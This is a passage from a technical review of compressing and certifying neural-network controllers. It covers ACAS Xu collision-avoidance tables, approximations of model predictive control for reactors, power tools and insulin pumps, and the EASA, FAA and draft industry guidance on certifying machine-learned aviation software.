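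Putting the scores into the diagrams would undo much of the compression. Two neighbouring states that both call for a weak left turn can share an end point if the diagram stores only the advice, but not if it must also store a score of −10 for one and −10.3 for the other. Boniol and colleagues estimate that storing the lowest cost alone would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger. They suggest handling the large regions that are always clear of conflict separately, which might free enough space for some of the scores. So far, the only small version that includes the scores is the network, which approximates them.

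### Ten properties on the exact tables

Decision diagrams also make it easy to test a property on an entire table. A program builds one diagram for the situations the property covers and another for the answers it forbids, then intersects both with the table's diagram. If the intersection is empty, the property holds at every grid point. Otherwise, the intersection is the complete set of violations.

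Boniol and colleagues tested the ten properties that Katz and colleagues wrote for the networks in 2017. Four fail on at least one of the five tables, and the violations also occur in the original tables.

| Property | Previous advisories in the 2017 test | Reluplex result for the networks | Tables that violate it, by previous advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | proved for 41 of 45 | clear of conflict, strong left, strong right |
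| 2 | all four turns | false for 35 of 36 | clear of conflict, strong left, strong right |
| 5 | clear of conflict | proved | weak right, strong right |
| 7 | clear of conflict | no answer | weak left, weak right |
| 8 | weak left | false | none |
| 3, 4, 6, 9, 10 | varies | proved | none |

Boniol and colleagues conclude that several properties proved for networks do not hold for the tables. However, Katz and colleagues tested properties 5 and 7 only when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", and the table for that case satisfies both. The violations are in tables for other previous advisories. Property 5, for example, requires a strong right turn, but an aircraft already turning right may not need one. Property 2 was false for nearly all the networks too. The table satisfies property 8 and the network does not, so the error there is probably in the network.

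This leaves property 1 as the only real contradiction. It requires the cost of the clear-of-conflict advisory to be at most 1,500 when the intruder is distant and much slower. But the diagrams contain no costs, and Boniol and colleagues do not explain how they translated the property. Property 2 also concerns costs, covers the same situations, and has the same results as property 1 on all five tables. Boniol and colleagues may have translated both properties into the same statement about the chosen advisory. If so, the 2026 test of property 1 checked something different from what Reluplex had proved.

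If the translation was faithful, the property may be badly chosen. Doubling every reward and penalty in the optimisation would double all the costs and leave every advisory unchanged. A property that sets a fixed limit of 1,500 could then fail even though the aircraft behaved as before.

The tables could also be at fault, since they come from an optimisation whose results nobody specified in advance. But the violations are weak evidence that the tables are dangerous. Properties 1, 2 and 7 concern intruders that are far away or well separated vertically, and property 5 applies only when the aircraft are within 500 ft of each other. Properties 3 and 4, which forbid a "clear of conflict" advisory when an intruder is close ahead, hold on all five tables. This is only mildly reassuring, because both properties hold automatically if the grid has no distance values between 1,500 and 1,800 ft. Boniol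 and colleagues do not report how many states each property covers.

For property 1, the most likely explanation seems to be a change of version, since the networks copy what Bak and Tran call an "early prototype" and not the certified tables. Testing property 1 on the prototype table, with its costs, would check this. If the prototype satisfies the property and the certified tables do not, the tables have changed. If the prototype also violates it, the networks satisfied the property only because they copied the table inaccurately.

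## Compressing controllers that have no table to check against

A computer can go through the ACAS Xu table entry by entry, which is why a safety net or a decision diagram can match it exactly. Most controllers have no such table. Chemical reactors, drones and insulin pumps, for example, can run on model predictive control (MPC), in which a program computes a new plan at every step. Engineers train neural networks to imitate these programs when the processor is too slow to run them in real time. The program can compute the right answer for any state, but there are infinitely many states, so nobody can check the network's answer in every one.

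### A controller that plans at every step

MPC uses a model of the system to predict what a series of inputs would lead to. It picks the best series, applies only the first input, and plans again after the next measurement.

Take an invented water tank. Let x be the distance of the water level from its target, in centimetres, and u the change that a pump makes in one minute, at most 1 cm up or down. With a plan of two steps, the program minimises

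x₁² + x₂² + u₀² + u₁²

where x₁ = x₀ + u₀ and x₂ = x₁ + u₁. The first two terms penalise a wrong level and the other two penalise pumping. If the level starts 1 cm too high, the best plan lowers it by 0.6 cm and then by 0.2 cm, at a total cost of 0.6. Removing the whole centimetre at once would cost 1. After the first minute the level is 0.4 cm too high and the program plans again. It now lowers the level by 0.24 cm instead of 0.2, because the new plan looks one minute further ahead.

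For a system this small, one can solve the problem for all states in advance. The pump's first move is

- u = 1 if x is −5/3 or less
- u = −0.6x if x is between −5/3 and 5/3
- u = −1 if x is 5/3 or more

Engineers call such a stored solution explicit MPC. It suits small linear systems, but the number of pieces can become enormous. Each input in the plan can be at its upper limit, at its lower limit or in between, so a two-step plan has nine combinations, a ten-step plan has 59,049 and a thirty-step plan has about 200 trillion. Many of these never occur (the tank uses five of its nine), but in the worst case the number of pieces still grows exponentially with the number of constraints, as Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen explain in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026). Nonlinear systems usually have no exact formula to store.

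A ReLU network with two hidden units can reproduce the tank's rule exactly:

u = 1 − 0.6·ReLU(x + 5/3) + 0.6·ReLU(x − 5/3)

Training would probably get the numbers slightly wrong. If it produced 1.6 in place of 5/3, the network would lower a level of 3 cm by 0.92 cm instead of 1 cm, and its error would never exceed 0.08 cm. Anyone can confirm that limit because both the rule and the network consist of straight pieces. With a nonlinear system, the only way to find the right input for a state is to run the MPC program for that state.

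Even modest errors can matter, because MPC often drives the system close to a limit. In simulations from *Firing Rate Neural Network Implementations of Model Predictive Control* (2026), networks equivalent to the MPC stayed within its state limits, but a perturbed version violated them.

### Leaving room for the network's errors

One remedy is to design the original MPC so that it stays safe even if every control input is off by up to a fixed amount, and then show that the network's error stays below that amount. Suppose the tank overflows at 5 cm above the target and the network's error is at most 0.1 cm per step. The plan must then keep the level below 4.9 cm after one step and below 4.8 cm after two. It may also use only 0.9 cm of the pump's range, so that the planned input plus the error never exceeds what the pump can deliver.

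These margins take up more of the operating range in systems that amplify deviations. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen simulated a drone that moves up and down with a thrust between −30 and 30 newtons. To tolerate errors of 3 newtons over a 30-step plan, they had to give up 31 per cent of the altitude range and 37 per cent of the speed range by the end of the plan.

In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (2018), Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues applied the idea to a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables and a 180-step plan. An earlier way of calculating the margins assumed that deviations grow at the worst possible rate at every step, so it would have allowed an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹, which no network could achieve. Hertneck and colleagues instead used the fact that feedback can pull a disturbed reactor back towards its plan, so old errors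 fade. This raised the tolerated error to 0.0051, for a coolant flow that ranges from 0 to 2. The limits still shrink by more than a quarter towards the end of the plan.

They then solved the MPC problem for 1.6 million states, trained a network on the answers and tested it on random trajectories. Each trajectory runs from a random starting state to a small zone around the target, where a simple controller with proven behaviour can take over. It passes if the network stays within the tolerated error of the MPC at every step. A statistical result called Hoeffding's inequality turns the share of passes, q, into a guarantee. With n independent trajectories and a confidence of 1 − δ, the true share is at least

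q − √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

Hertneck and colleagues ran 34,980 trajectories, and 99.87 per cent passed. At their chosen confidence of 99 per cent, the margin is √(5.298 / 69,960), or 0.87 percentage points, so at least 99.0 per cent of starting states lead to a trajectory that passes.

That is exactly the share they had set out to prove, and 46 failures would have been one too many. The result was this close because their procedure keeps adding trajectories until the test succeeds. Strictly, Hoeffding's inequality holds for a number of trajectories fixed in advance, and repeated testing gives a poor network extra chances to pass by luck. The repeated testing probably did no harm here, because the inequality gives a loose bound when failures are rare. A calculation designed for pass-or-fail results puts the failure rate below 0.2 per cent with the same confidence.

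The guarantee assumes that the real reactor behaves exactly like the model and starts from the same spread of states as in the test. If both hold, a pass implies that the reactor stays within its limits and settles near the target. A failure means only that the error was too large at some point, which does not imply an accident.

The number of test trajectories does not depend on how many variables the system has, which makes the method attractive for larger systems. However, the number rises steeply with the reliability to be shown. Proving 99.9999 per cent reliability this way would take 2.6 trillion trajectories without a failure, compared with a few million by the rule of three. For the reactor, the whole procedure, including generating the training data, took about 500 hours on a four-core computer. It cut the time per decision from 0.71 seconds, too slow for a model that advances in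 steps of 0.1 seconds, to 3 milliseconds. Several later studies rely on the same inequality, according to the review *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023).

### Covering the states instead of sampling them

Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen replace the random test with a calculation that is meant to hold for every state. If the network is accurate at a training state, and neither the network nor the MPC can change quickly, then the network must also be accurate nearby. At a distance d from the training state, the error is at most

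E + (L₁ + L₂) · d

where E is the largest error at the training states, and L₁ and L₂ are the fastest rates at which the MPC and the network can change. These rates are called Lipschitz constants.

They tried this on a simulated reactor with four state variables. The tolerated error was 0.05, a tenth of the input range, and they allowed 0.01 of it at the training states. With rates of 3.15 for the MPC and 3.5 for the network, every state must lie within

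(0.05 − 0.01) / (3.15 + 3.5) ≈ 0.006

of a training state. This took 6.4 million training states. In 16,000 decisions from new starting points, the largest error was 0.0009, far below the limit, and the network was about 35 times faster than the MPC.

The calculation is only as reliable as the two rates. The network's rate is certain to stay below 3.5 because the training procedure rescales the weights. The MPC's rate, however, is estimated from small test changes at 10,000 states, and the MPC could change faster in a narrow region between them. The certification therefore depends partly on sampling. The theorem also requires each state and its nearby training state to be in the same smooth region of the MPC's behaviour, and Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that close spacing alone does not ensure this.

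The time needed to cover the space also grows quickly with the number of variables. At 20.7 milliseconds per solution, computing the MPC's answers for 6.4 million states takes about 37 hours. A fifth variable with the same range would multiply the number of states on a regular grid by more than a hundred, and the computation would take about half a year.

### Moving the output to the nearest safe input

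The network does not have to be accurate if a later step corrects its output. In projection, the software works out which inputs are safe in the current state and picks the one closest to the network's output:

u = argmin (v − u_net)², over all safe inputs v

If the tank is at 4.7 cm and the network asks for a rise of 0.5 cm, the software allows only 0.3 cm.

The difficult part is defining "safe". The designers need a set of states from which some permitted input always keeps the system in the set. Checking that the next state is within the limits is not enough, just as the earlier car had to brake while there was still room to stop. The designers must also trust the model that predicts the next state, or shrink the set to allow for its errors.

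With such a set, the system stays within its limits whatever the network does. But projection alone does not make the controller useful. A network that always outputs a rise of 1 cm would fill the tank to 5 cm and hold it there forever, without breaking any limit.

When a system has several inputs and many constraints, finding the nearest safe input is an optimisation problem that the processor has to solve at every step. *Safe and Efficient Model Predictive Control Using Neural Networks* (2022) presents a network design for linear systems that avoids this step. The network works from the interior of the safe set instead of pulling outputs back to it. On a test system with three state variables, it was faster to train and run than the alternatives and controlled the system about as well. That test is much simpler than a collision avoidance problem with two moving aircraft.

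### A quantity that has to fall

A Lyapunov function lets us show, without computing any trajectory, that a system will reach its target. It assigns each state a number that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. For MPC, the cost of the best plan is often such a function. In the tank, that cost is 0.6x² when the pump is not at its limit. Starting 1 cm from the target, it falls from 0.6 to 0.096 in the first minute and keeps falling.

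An imperfect network weakens the result. With an error of up to 0.08 cm, a level x changes to 0.4x plus or minus 0.08. The level is sure to move closer to the target only while it is more than 0.13 cm away, so it ends up somewhere within 0.13 cm of the target. Hertneck and colleagues avoid this by switching to the simple controller near the target. *A safety governor for learning explicit MPC controllers from data* (2025) proposes a network structure for linear systems that removes the error near the target.

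Barrier functions are the corresponding tool for proving safety. They are negative in safe states and positive in forbidden ones, and the proof shows that no step can lead from a negative value to a positive one. For the tank, the level's distance from the target in cm, minus 5, is such a function. If the level starts within 5 cm of the target, it is at most 4.08 cm away a minute later, even with the imperfect network.

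For a nonlinear system, nobody knows in advance which Lyapunov function will work. In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao proposed training the function together with the controller. One program adjusts two networks, one for each, while another searches for states in which the function fails to fall. Each counterexample goes into the training data. When the search proves that none are left, the controller is stable throughout the region searched, provided the model of the system is right. They demonstrated the method on small problems such as balancing an inverted pendulum. The search has to cover the whole region, so adding variables makes it harder, much as it does for the collision avoidance proofs.

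Another option is to check the decrease during operation, one plan at a time. In the method of *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026), the controller always keeps a stored plan that satisfies every limit. The network proposes a new plan, and the controller uses the model to calculate where it would lead. It accepts the proposal only if the plan respects all the limits and costs no more than the stored one, apart from a small allowance. Otherwise it continues with the stored plan. The cost V of the plan in use then satisfies

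V(next step) ≤ V(now) − (1 − c) · (cost of the current step)

where c is the fraction of the decrease that the allowance may use up. This holds for any network, even an untrained one, which would simply have most of its proposals rejected. Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, had used a similar check for networks that imitate an MPC.

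The proof needs a correct model and a zone around the target in which a known controller is safe. For a simulated quadcopter and a chain of masses, the 2026 study checked that zone only at densely spaced points, so the guarantees for these two systems are conditional. The processor must also evaluate a whole plan at every step, which takes less computation than searching for the best plan but more than running the network alone.

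### An impact wrench

Networks that replace MPC have also run on real hardware, though with weaker guarantees than those for the simulated reactors. Benazet, Ricca and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool*, built one for a power tool that tightens bolts with a rotating hammer, which strikes about every 27 milliseconds. If the hammer rebounds too far, it hits the end of its groove, and the resulting vibration can injure the operator and wear out the tool. The controller has to choose a motor torque every millisecond. The MPC took 116 milliseconds on average, even on a desktop processor, while the network took 0.24 milliseconds.

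They used the test of Hertneck and colleagues on 35,000 simulated trajectories. The network stayed within 2 per cent of the MPC throughout 97.99 per cent of them, which guarantees a true share of at least 97.1 per cent. However, this MPC has no margin for errors in its input, and it can exceed the limit on the hammer, at a penalty, if necessary. The test therefore shows that the network usually copies the MPC closely, but it does not prove that the hammer stays within its limit.

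On the real tool, a microcontroller ran the network a thousand times a second. The published run lasted one second, or about 37 impacts. The network was meant to hold the angle at each impact at 0.2 radians, but the angle settled at 0.16, probably because the real tool differs from the model. All 35,000 simulated trajectories used that model, so they could not have revealed the difference. The hammer stayed within its limit under the network, but it also did under the old controller in the same run, because the bolt offered only moderate resistance.

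### An artificial pancreas

People with type 1 diabetes can wear a system that measures their glucose and adjusts an insulin pump automatically. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low glucose, known as hypoglycaemia. Boris Kovatchev and colleagues at the University of Virginia trained a network on about 4.5 million simulated days of their MPC. The University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) describes the trial, in which 15 adults spent 20 hours in a hotel with each version. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a systematic review, gives the detailed results:

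| | Original MPC | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Time with glucose at 70–180 mg/dL | 87.25% | 86.08% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.79% | 1.88% |
| Mean glucose | 132.3 mg/dL | 130.0 mg/dL |
| Time to compute a dose | 8.3 ms | 1.4 ms |

Both programs also ran side by side on the same measurements, and their doses differed by only 0.031 units per hour on average. This tests the copy better than the glucose values do, because glucose also depends on meals and activity. The network needs no iterative solver, so it could run on the weak processor inside a pump. That matters more than the gain in speed, which looks modest for a device that typically sets a dose every five minutes.

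The network in a later system called AIDANET mainly saves memory, taking up 11 kilobytes instead of about 3,500. The review reports that 99 per cent of its small automatic doses were within 0.032 units of the original program's, and that none differed while glucose was below 70 mg/dL. At one dose every five minutes, the remaining 1 per cent amounts to about three doses a day. The agreement at low glucose provides only limited reassurance, because insulin acts for hours and the dose that causes hypoglycaemia usually comes earlier, while glucose is still normal or high.

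Pryor and colleagues (2025), in *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems*, tested AIDANET on six adults in their daily lives for a week and compared it with a week of usual care. Glucose was in range 66.4 per cent of the time with AIDANET and 63.3 per cent with usual care. It was below range 1.6 per cent of the time with AIDANET and 0.9 per cent with usual care. With six people, chance could explain both differences. Usual care meant the participants' own commercial systems, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of compression. The larger trial advertised in UVA Health's *Fully Closed Loop Study for Adults ages 18 and up* will not isolate it either, because both of its groups use AIDANET.

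Neither insulin study includes a proof like those for the reactors. The evidence is close agreement with the MPC, along with simulations and short supervised trials, and it cannot reveal rare overdoses. The MPC is also a weaker reference here, because its model of a patient cannot predict an unannounced meal.

### When nothing was compressed

In 2016, Julian and colleagues suggested training a controller by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. This method has no original controller to copy, so engineers can't measure an agreement rate, store correct answers in a safety net, or set a margin for the network's deviation from an MPC.

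The rewards cannot simply replace the missing reference. If the penalty is 1,000 points for a collision and 10 for an alert, as in the earlier example, a controller that causes one extra collision but avoids 101 alerts gets a better score, although no authority would accept that as a requirement. The ACAS Xu table depends on similar trade-offs, but dynamic programming at least finds the best choice in every grid state, given the model and the penalties. A controller trained by trial and error may be far from the best choice in situations it rarely met in training, and there is no list of correct answers to check it against.

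The requirement therefore has to concern the controlled system. Projection, Lyapunov functions, barrier functions and the control envelope that Teuber and colleagues used for VerticalCAS all remain available, because they depend on what an input does and not on how the controller computed it. The online check of plans and costs was also used without a reference controller, on a network trained without any MPC solutions to imitate. All of these methods need a trustworthy model and a definition of safety worked out beforehand.

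Both are hard to obtain for insulin. In *Intelligent Control with Artificial Neural Networks for Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*, de Farias and Bessa (2022) designed a controller that needs no model of the patient. Its network keeps adapting during use, and they analysed its stability with a Lyapunov function. But even with a stable controller, blood glucose can fall dangerously low before it reaches the target, and a pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. The review *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* describes reinforcement learning as attractive for this task, but suggests that machine learning may for now be more useful for making proven controllers efficient than for replacing them.

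A compressed controller can also become a learned one. Kovatchev hopes the Virginia network will learn from its wearer's data. Each update would deliberately move the network away from the MPC, so the 4.5 million simulated days of agreement would no longer show that its doses are right.

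## What a certification authority would need to see

Testing cannot show that failures are as rare as aviation rules demand, so an authority also examines how developers specified, wrote and checked the software. Under the main standard for this, DO-178C (2011), developers trace every requirement to code and measure how much of the code their tests exercise, but these steps reveal little about a neural network.

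### Full coverage from one test

DO-178C grades software by the worst effect a failure could have: catastrophic (level A), hazardous (B), major (C), minor (D) or none (E). At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

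Suppose a program advises a turn if an intruder is within 6,000 ft and approaching. Level A requires three tests: a near intruder approaching, a near one flying away, and a distant one approaching. If the third is missing, the coverage measurement shows that nobody has tested the distance limit. Code that no test reaches may also be unnecessary or point to a missing requirement.

Almost the only decision in a program that runs a ReLU network is whether a unit's weighted sum is negative. A released ACAS Xu network runs this check 300 times for a single encounter, once for each hidden unit. Some sums will be negative and others positive, so both outcomes occur. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test case can therefore give 100 per cent coverage. The same test case would almost certainly still give 100 per cent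 coverage if someone replaced all 13,305 numbers in the network with random ones.

Coverage is as uninformative for a score table as it is for a network. But manufacturers can compare their copy of the ACAS Xu tables bit by bit with the official one, while a network's weights have no official version to compare against.

Engineers cannot trace a neural network's weights to any requirement, a problem the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. The agency expects its top-level regulations to work for trained networks, because those regulations require only that a system perform its intended function and that its failures be mitigated to an acceptable level. It considers the more detailed guidance on software and complex hardware inadequate. Failure analysis is also harder, because engineers may be unable to list the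 ways a network could fail.

### The European guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published the most detailed proposal for filling the gap. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, released in March 2024, is not binding, but EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects. Its central idea is learning assurance, which means planned evidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, so that the trained model meets its requirements and handles new inputs.

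Aviation engineers usually draw development as a V. The left side runs down from the requirements for the aircraft to the requirements for each piece of software, and the right side runs back up through tests at each level. EASA's W-shaped process adds a second V for training. Developers prepare the data, train the model and verify it. They then convert it into a program for the aircraft's computer and verify it again, because the conversion can change its outputs. The objectives below matter most for a compressed controller.

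| Objective | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| LM-04 | Set measurable limits on how much worse the model may perform on new inputs |
| LM-10 | Verify the trained model against its requirements |
| LM-11 | Analyse whether training gives stable results when the data or starting weights change |
| LM-12 | Verify that the model's outputs are stable under disturbances such as sensor noise |
| LM-13 | Verify robustness in adverse conditions, including inputs outside the expected range |
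| LM-14 | Check the limits from LM-04 with test data |
| IMP-06 | Verify that the conversion has preserved the model's properties |
| IMP-11 | Verify the requirements again with the model installed on the aircraft's computer |

EASA calls formal methods promising for LM-13 but says they appear limited to local evaluations. This is now too pessimistic for ACAS Xu, because three programs in the 2026 verification competition settled all the ACAS Xu problems, one of which covers a network's whole input space.

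The greater obstacle is criticality. EASA will not initially accept level A or B networks that are trained on labelled examples. Christensen and colleagues write that an incorrect collision avoidance advisory could have catastrophic consequences, so a network for a large aircraft would probably be at one of these levels.

EASA also does not allow a network to be given a lower level on the grounds that other software in the same unit protects against its errors. Developers might otherwise have made this argument for a Simplex system, since its trusted controller can take over from the network at any time. The argument would be weaker for a safety net, which corrects only errors that engineers found in advance.

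A separate scale describes how much authority the system has. At Level 1 a person decides and acts with the system's help, at Level 2 the system can act under a person's full oversight, and at Level 3 it acts with only remote monitoring or no monitoring. The same collision avoidance network could be at any of these levels. Christensen and colleagues assume that a pilot first judges whether an advisory is safe to follow, which suggests Level 1. A drone that turns automatically would be at Level 2 or 3, depending on the role of its remote pilot.

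Issue 02 covers only Levels 1 and 2. EASA (2026) has since released Proposed Issue 03, which adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning. It took comments on the proposal until 12 August. Guidance on reinforcement learning would matter for controllers that have no table or MPC to imitate.

Binding rules are further off. EASA proposed a first set of specifications in November 2025, in response to the European Union's AI Act. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026.

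### A joint standard that is still a draft

European and American regulators usually rely on standards that industry committees write together. For machine learning, the committee is a joint group of EUROCAE, which calls it WG-114, and its American counterpart SAE International, which calls it G-34. The group reviewed the gaps in existing standards in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). It is now writing a standard meant to fill them, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 (AS6983 in earlier papers) in the United States.

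The standard is late. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments and aimed to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). In late 2026 EUROCAE's web page, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

The first issue will not cover the most critical systems either. The 2025 draft covers only models that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze, and only up to level C. Developers cannot use the standard for a system whose safety assessment calls for level A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on initial guidance for those levels. A separate report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

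The compressed networks for ACAS Xu fit the technical part of this scope well, since they learn from labelled examples (the table's scores) and do not change in flight, but the level probably excludes them.

### The American approach

The FAA has preferred to start with individual projects and write general guidance later. For each project, the applicant and the agency agree on suitable evidence and record it in an issue paper. The FAA wants to begin with less critical functions. It also wants to take on "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, before "learning" systems, which keep changing in use. An artificial pancreas that adapted to its wearer would be a learning system.

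According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft standard emphasises the development process over the finished model. It has told industry which characteristics of the model it wants to see in the requirements:

- how closely the outputs match the expected ones
- how the model behaves inside and outside the conditions it was designed for
- its expected error
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
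- how much the outputs change when an input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

For a network with a complete table behind it, engineers can measure most of these directly, which developers of image-recognition systems cannot do.

The FAA's approach may also make certification easier for small drones. The roadmap suggests that level D may be enough for a small unmanned aircraft even if a failure could lead to loss of control, because such an aircraft endangers fewer people than an airliner. The compressed networks for ACAS sXu might then qualify long before a version for larger aircraft. But a collision avoidance system also protects the other aircraft, which may carry passengers, so an authority might still insist on a higher level.

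### An assurance case for ACAS Xu

Before any of this guidance was complete, Damour and colleagues drafted an assurance case that a manufacturer could put to an authority. An assurance case links a claim about a system to the evidence for it through explicit steps of reasoning. Their notation also includes backing, the reasons to trust a step, and defeaters, circumstances in which the conclusion might be false. The full case for a network with a safety net has about 120 elements, and the paper sets out three parts of it.

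| Claim | Reasoning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The system's requirements are properly defined | The table's decisions are the reference, so the network and the safety net must both match them, and the switch must choose correctly between the two | The ACAS Xu standard and the requirements derived from it |
| Engineers have found and mitigated the situations in which the network is not robust | Each box either passes or goes into the safety net | Proofs for each box |
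| The system does what it is meant to do | It matches the table, and its behaviour in whole encounters can be compared with that of the table-based system | Simulated encounters |

The second claim has the most detailed argument. To reject that argument, a critic would have to find a fault in one of its steps, such as a bug in the verifier or a box that the switch misses.

The format also makes it easier to see which part a known problem affects. The proofs cover only aircraft at the same altitude with one pair of speeds, so the evidence is narrower than the claim. The rule for boxes can miss a turn that the table gives at a single grid point, which is a fault in the reasoning. For the first claim, Damour and colleagues mention both functional and performance requirements but work out only the functional ones.

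They raise one defeater themselves, which is that matching standardised data may not be enough to show that the system conforms, because the network is opaque. They answer it with the simulated encounters, which are a reasonable check for gross errors but have the limits of all random testing.

A follow-up paper, *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022), rearranges the argument to fit the coming standard. It offers reusable patterns that link the results of each development step to the standard's objectives, and applies them to ACAS Xu. Several of its authors sit on the standards committee, but the paper carries a disclaimer that it is a free interpretation of a draft and may need changes once the standard is final. Christensen and colleagues note that it was published without software that others could use to check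 the results.

### Does zero disagreement meet the objectives?

Christensen and colleagues go through EASA's objectives and argue that their safety nets meet many of them automatically, because the combined system always matches the table at the grid points. This argument satisfies an authority more fully for some objectives than for others.

Their best case is LM-04, on new inputs. The usual approach takes a statistical limit from learning theory. One of the simplest such limits says that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, a network's error rate on new inputs exceeds its error rate on n random training examples by no more than

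√((b · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where b is the number of bits needed to store the weights. Each HorizontalCAS network has 21,105 numbers of 32 bits, so b is 675,360, and its table has 53,792 states. For 95 per cent confidence, the limit comes to 209 percentage points, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. Bringing it down to one percentage point would take about 2.3 billion training examples. More refined limits exist, but EASA itself acknowledges that they are typically too loose for large networks, according to Christensen and colleagues.

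The safety net avoids the problem because, with rounded inputs, the combined system matches the table exactly. This is a better guarantee than statistics could provide, but an authority would also want evidence of how well a system that rounds a bearing by up to 4.5 degrees avoids collisions, compared with one that interpolates.

Proposed Issue 03 splits this objective into a limit that developers set in advance and one that they establish after training. The second is much easier to meet, even by statistics. Once the network is fixed, the term b · ln 2 drops out, and 53,792 fresh random inputs would be enough to estimate the network's error rate to within about half a percentage point. Christensen and colleagues claim only that their method meets the second objective, since the theoretical limits remain too loose for the first. They could arguably claim the first as well. The list of corrections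 brings the combined system's error to zero whatever network the training produces, so a developer can promise that result in advance. Whether EASA would accept this argument depends on whether the objective applies to the network alone or to the whole unit.

LM-10 and IMP-11 require developers to verify requirements. If the requirement is to match the table at every grid point, the exhaustive check fully verifies it for LM-10. For IMP-11, EASA also expects tests on the aircraft's own computer, and then with the network connected to the surrounding systems, including the sensors. The published check ran on a workstation. Repeating it on an aircraft computer would take only hours and would avoid having to analyse differences between the two machines. Testing with the sensors would still have to be done separately, because the grid points don't include sensor errors.

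LM-12, on stability, is harder to grant. HorizontalCAS rounds a bearing of 4.4 degrees to 0 and a bearing of 4.6 degrees to 9, so sensor noise of 0.2 degrees can shift the network's input by 9 degrees and may change the advisory. The table with rounded inputs would do the same, so the network is no less stable than its reference, but agreement with the table does not show that either is stable enough. Engineers can use the results of the exhaustive check to analyse stability, by looking up which neighbouring grid points have different advisories.

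The check also leaves a gap under LM-13, which includes inputs from outside the expected conditions. HorizontalCAS covers intruders up to 56,000 ft away, but the standard requires surveillance out to about 85,000 ft for head-on encounters, so even a complete check of the grid does not cover an intruder 70,000 ft away.

Christensen and colleagues do not discuss LM-11, the stability of the training process. They trained every network five times and kept the best, and the results for wider networks varied considerably between runs. A bad run lengthens the list of corrections without changing any advisory, so LM-11 matters much less here than in most applications, where such variation would worry an authority.

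### Is the table the requirement?

All these results depend on treating the table as the requirement, and there are good reasons to do so. According to Damour and colleagues, authorities have recognised the standardised tables, so if a controller gives the same outputs, its turns should not have to be proved safe again. The table is also exact enough for a program to check whether an advisory matches it, whereas people could disagree about whether a controller meets a requirement such as "turn in good time".

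But the table is only one design for avoiding collisions, and nobody specified its advisories beforehand. If the table were the requirement, a network would have to reproduce every side effect of its coarse grid. A network that advised a turn one second earlier than the table, because its scores change smoothly, would count as wrong. The certified tables also violate some of the properties that researchers have proposed for ACAS Xu, and an exact copy would inherit any faults in them like the ones Bak and Tran found in the early networks.

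The regulators' wording supports this second view because it concerns a system's purpose, and reproducing a table would be an odd description of that purpose. Under the American rules, the test is whether a system performs its intended function. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, suggests asking applicants what high-level task the system is meant to support.

An FAA initiative called Overarching Properties, which influenced Damour and colleagues' notation, separates the questions of whether the specified behaviour is the right one (intent), whether the system behaves as specified (correctness), and whether any parts the specification does not require are harmless (innocuity). Agreement with the table is evidence of correctness. Evidence of intent has to come from the people who designed and approved the table.

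For an exact replacement, that division of labour seems acceptable. If someone found a dangerous entry in the certified tables, the standard would need correcting for every manufacturer, whether or not its system used compression. Rejecting only the compressed version would not improve safety, because the tables it replaces contain the same entry.

A developer whose network only approximates the table cannot rely on this argument. Suppose a network disagrees with the table in 2 per cent of states but has fewer near mid-air collisions in simulation. To claim that the disagreements are improvements, the developer has to give up the table as the requirement and show that whole encounters are safe, with all the difficulties of closed-loop proofs. Aviation does, however, allow developers to deliver software with known faults documented in open problem reports, and the 2025 slides on the draft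 standard mention these reports for trained models. A short list of harmless disagreements might be acceptable in that form, but a list of 814,000, as in VerticalCAS, would be hard to review.

Even an exact copy of the best advisories does not cover everything the standard specifies. The five advisories used in research are a simplified version of the official set. Christensen and colleagues compare HorizontalCAS with the official system and find that the official advisories tell an aircraft to turn towards a particular track angle. The standard also provides for reversals, coordination between aircraft, and combinations of horizontal and vertical advisories. A manufacturer would have to show that the complete system gives the right outputs, including the scores where other software needs them.

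### What an explanation could add

EASA wants developers to be able to explain how a model produces its results. It distinguishes explanations for engineers, authorities and accident investigators from explanations for the people who use the system. Explanations for the first group should help to find errors, reveal where a model stops working and support the case that it has no unintended functions. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention heat maps, which show which parts of an image influenced an output, and methods that extract rules from a network.

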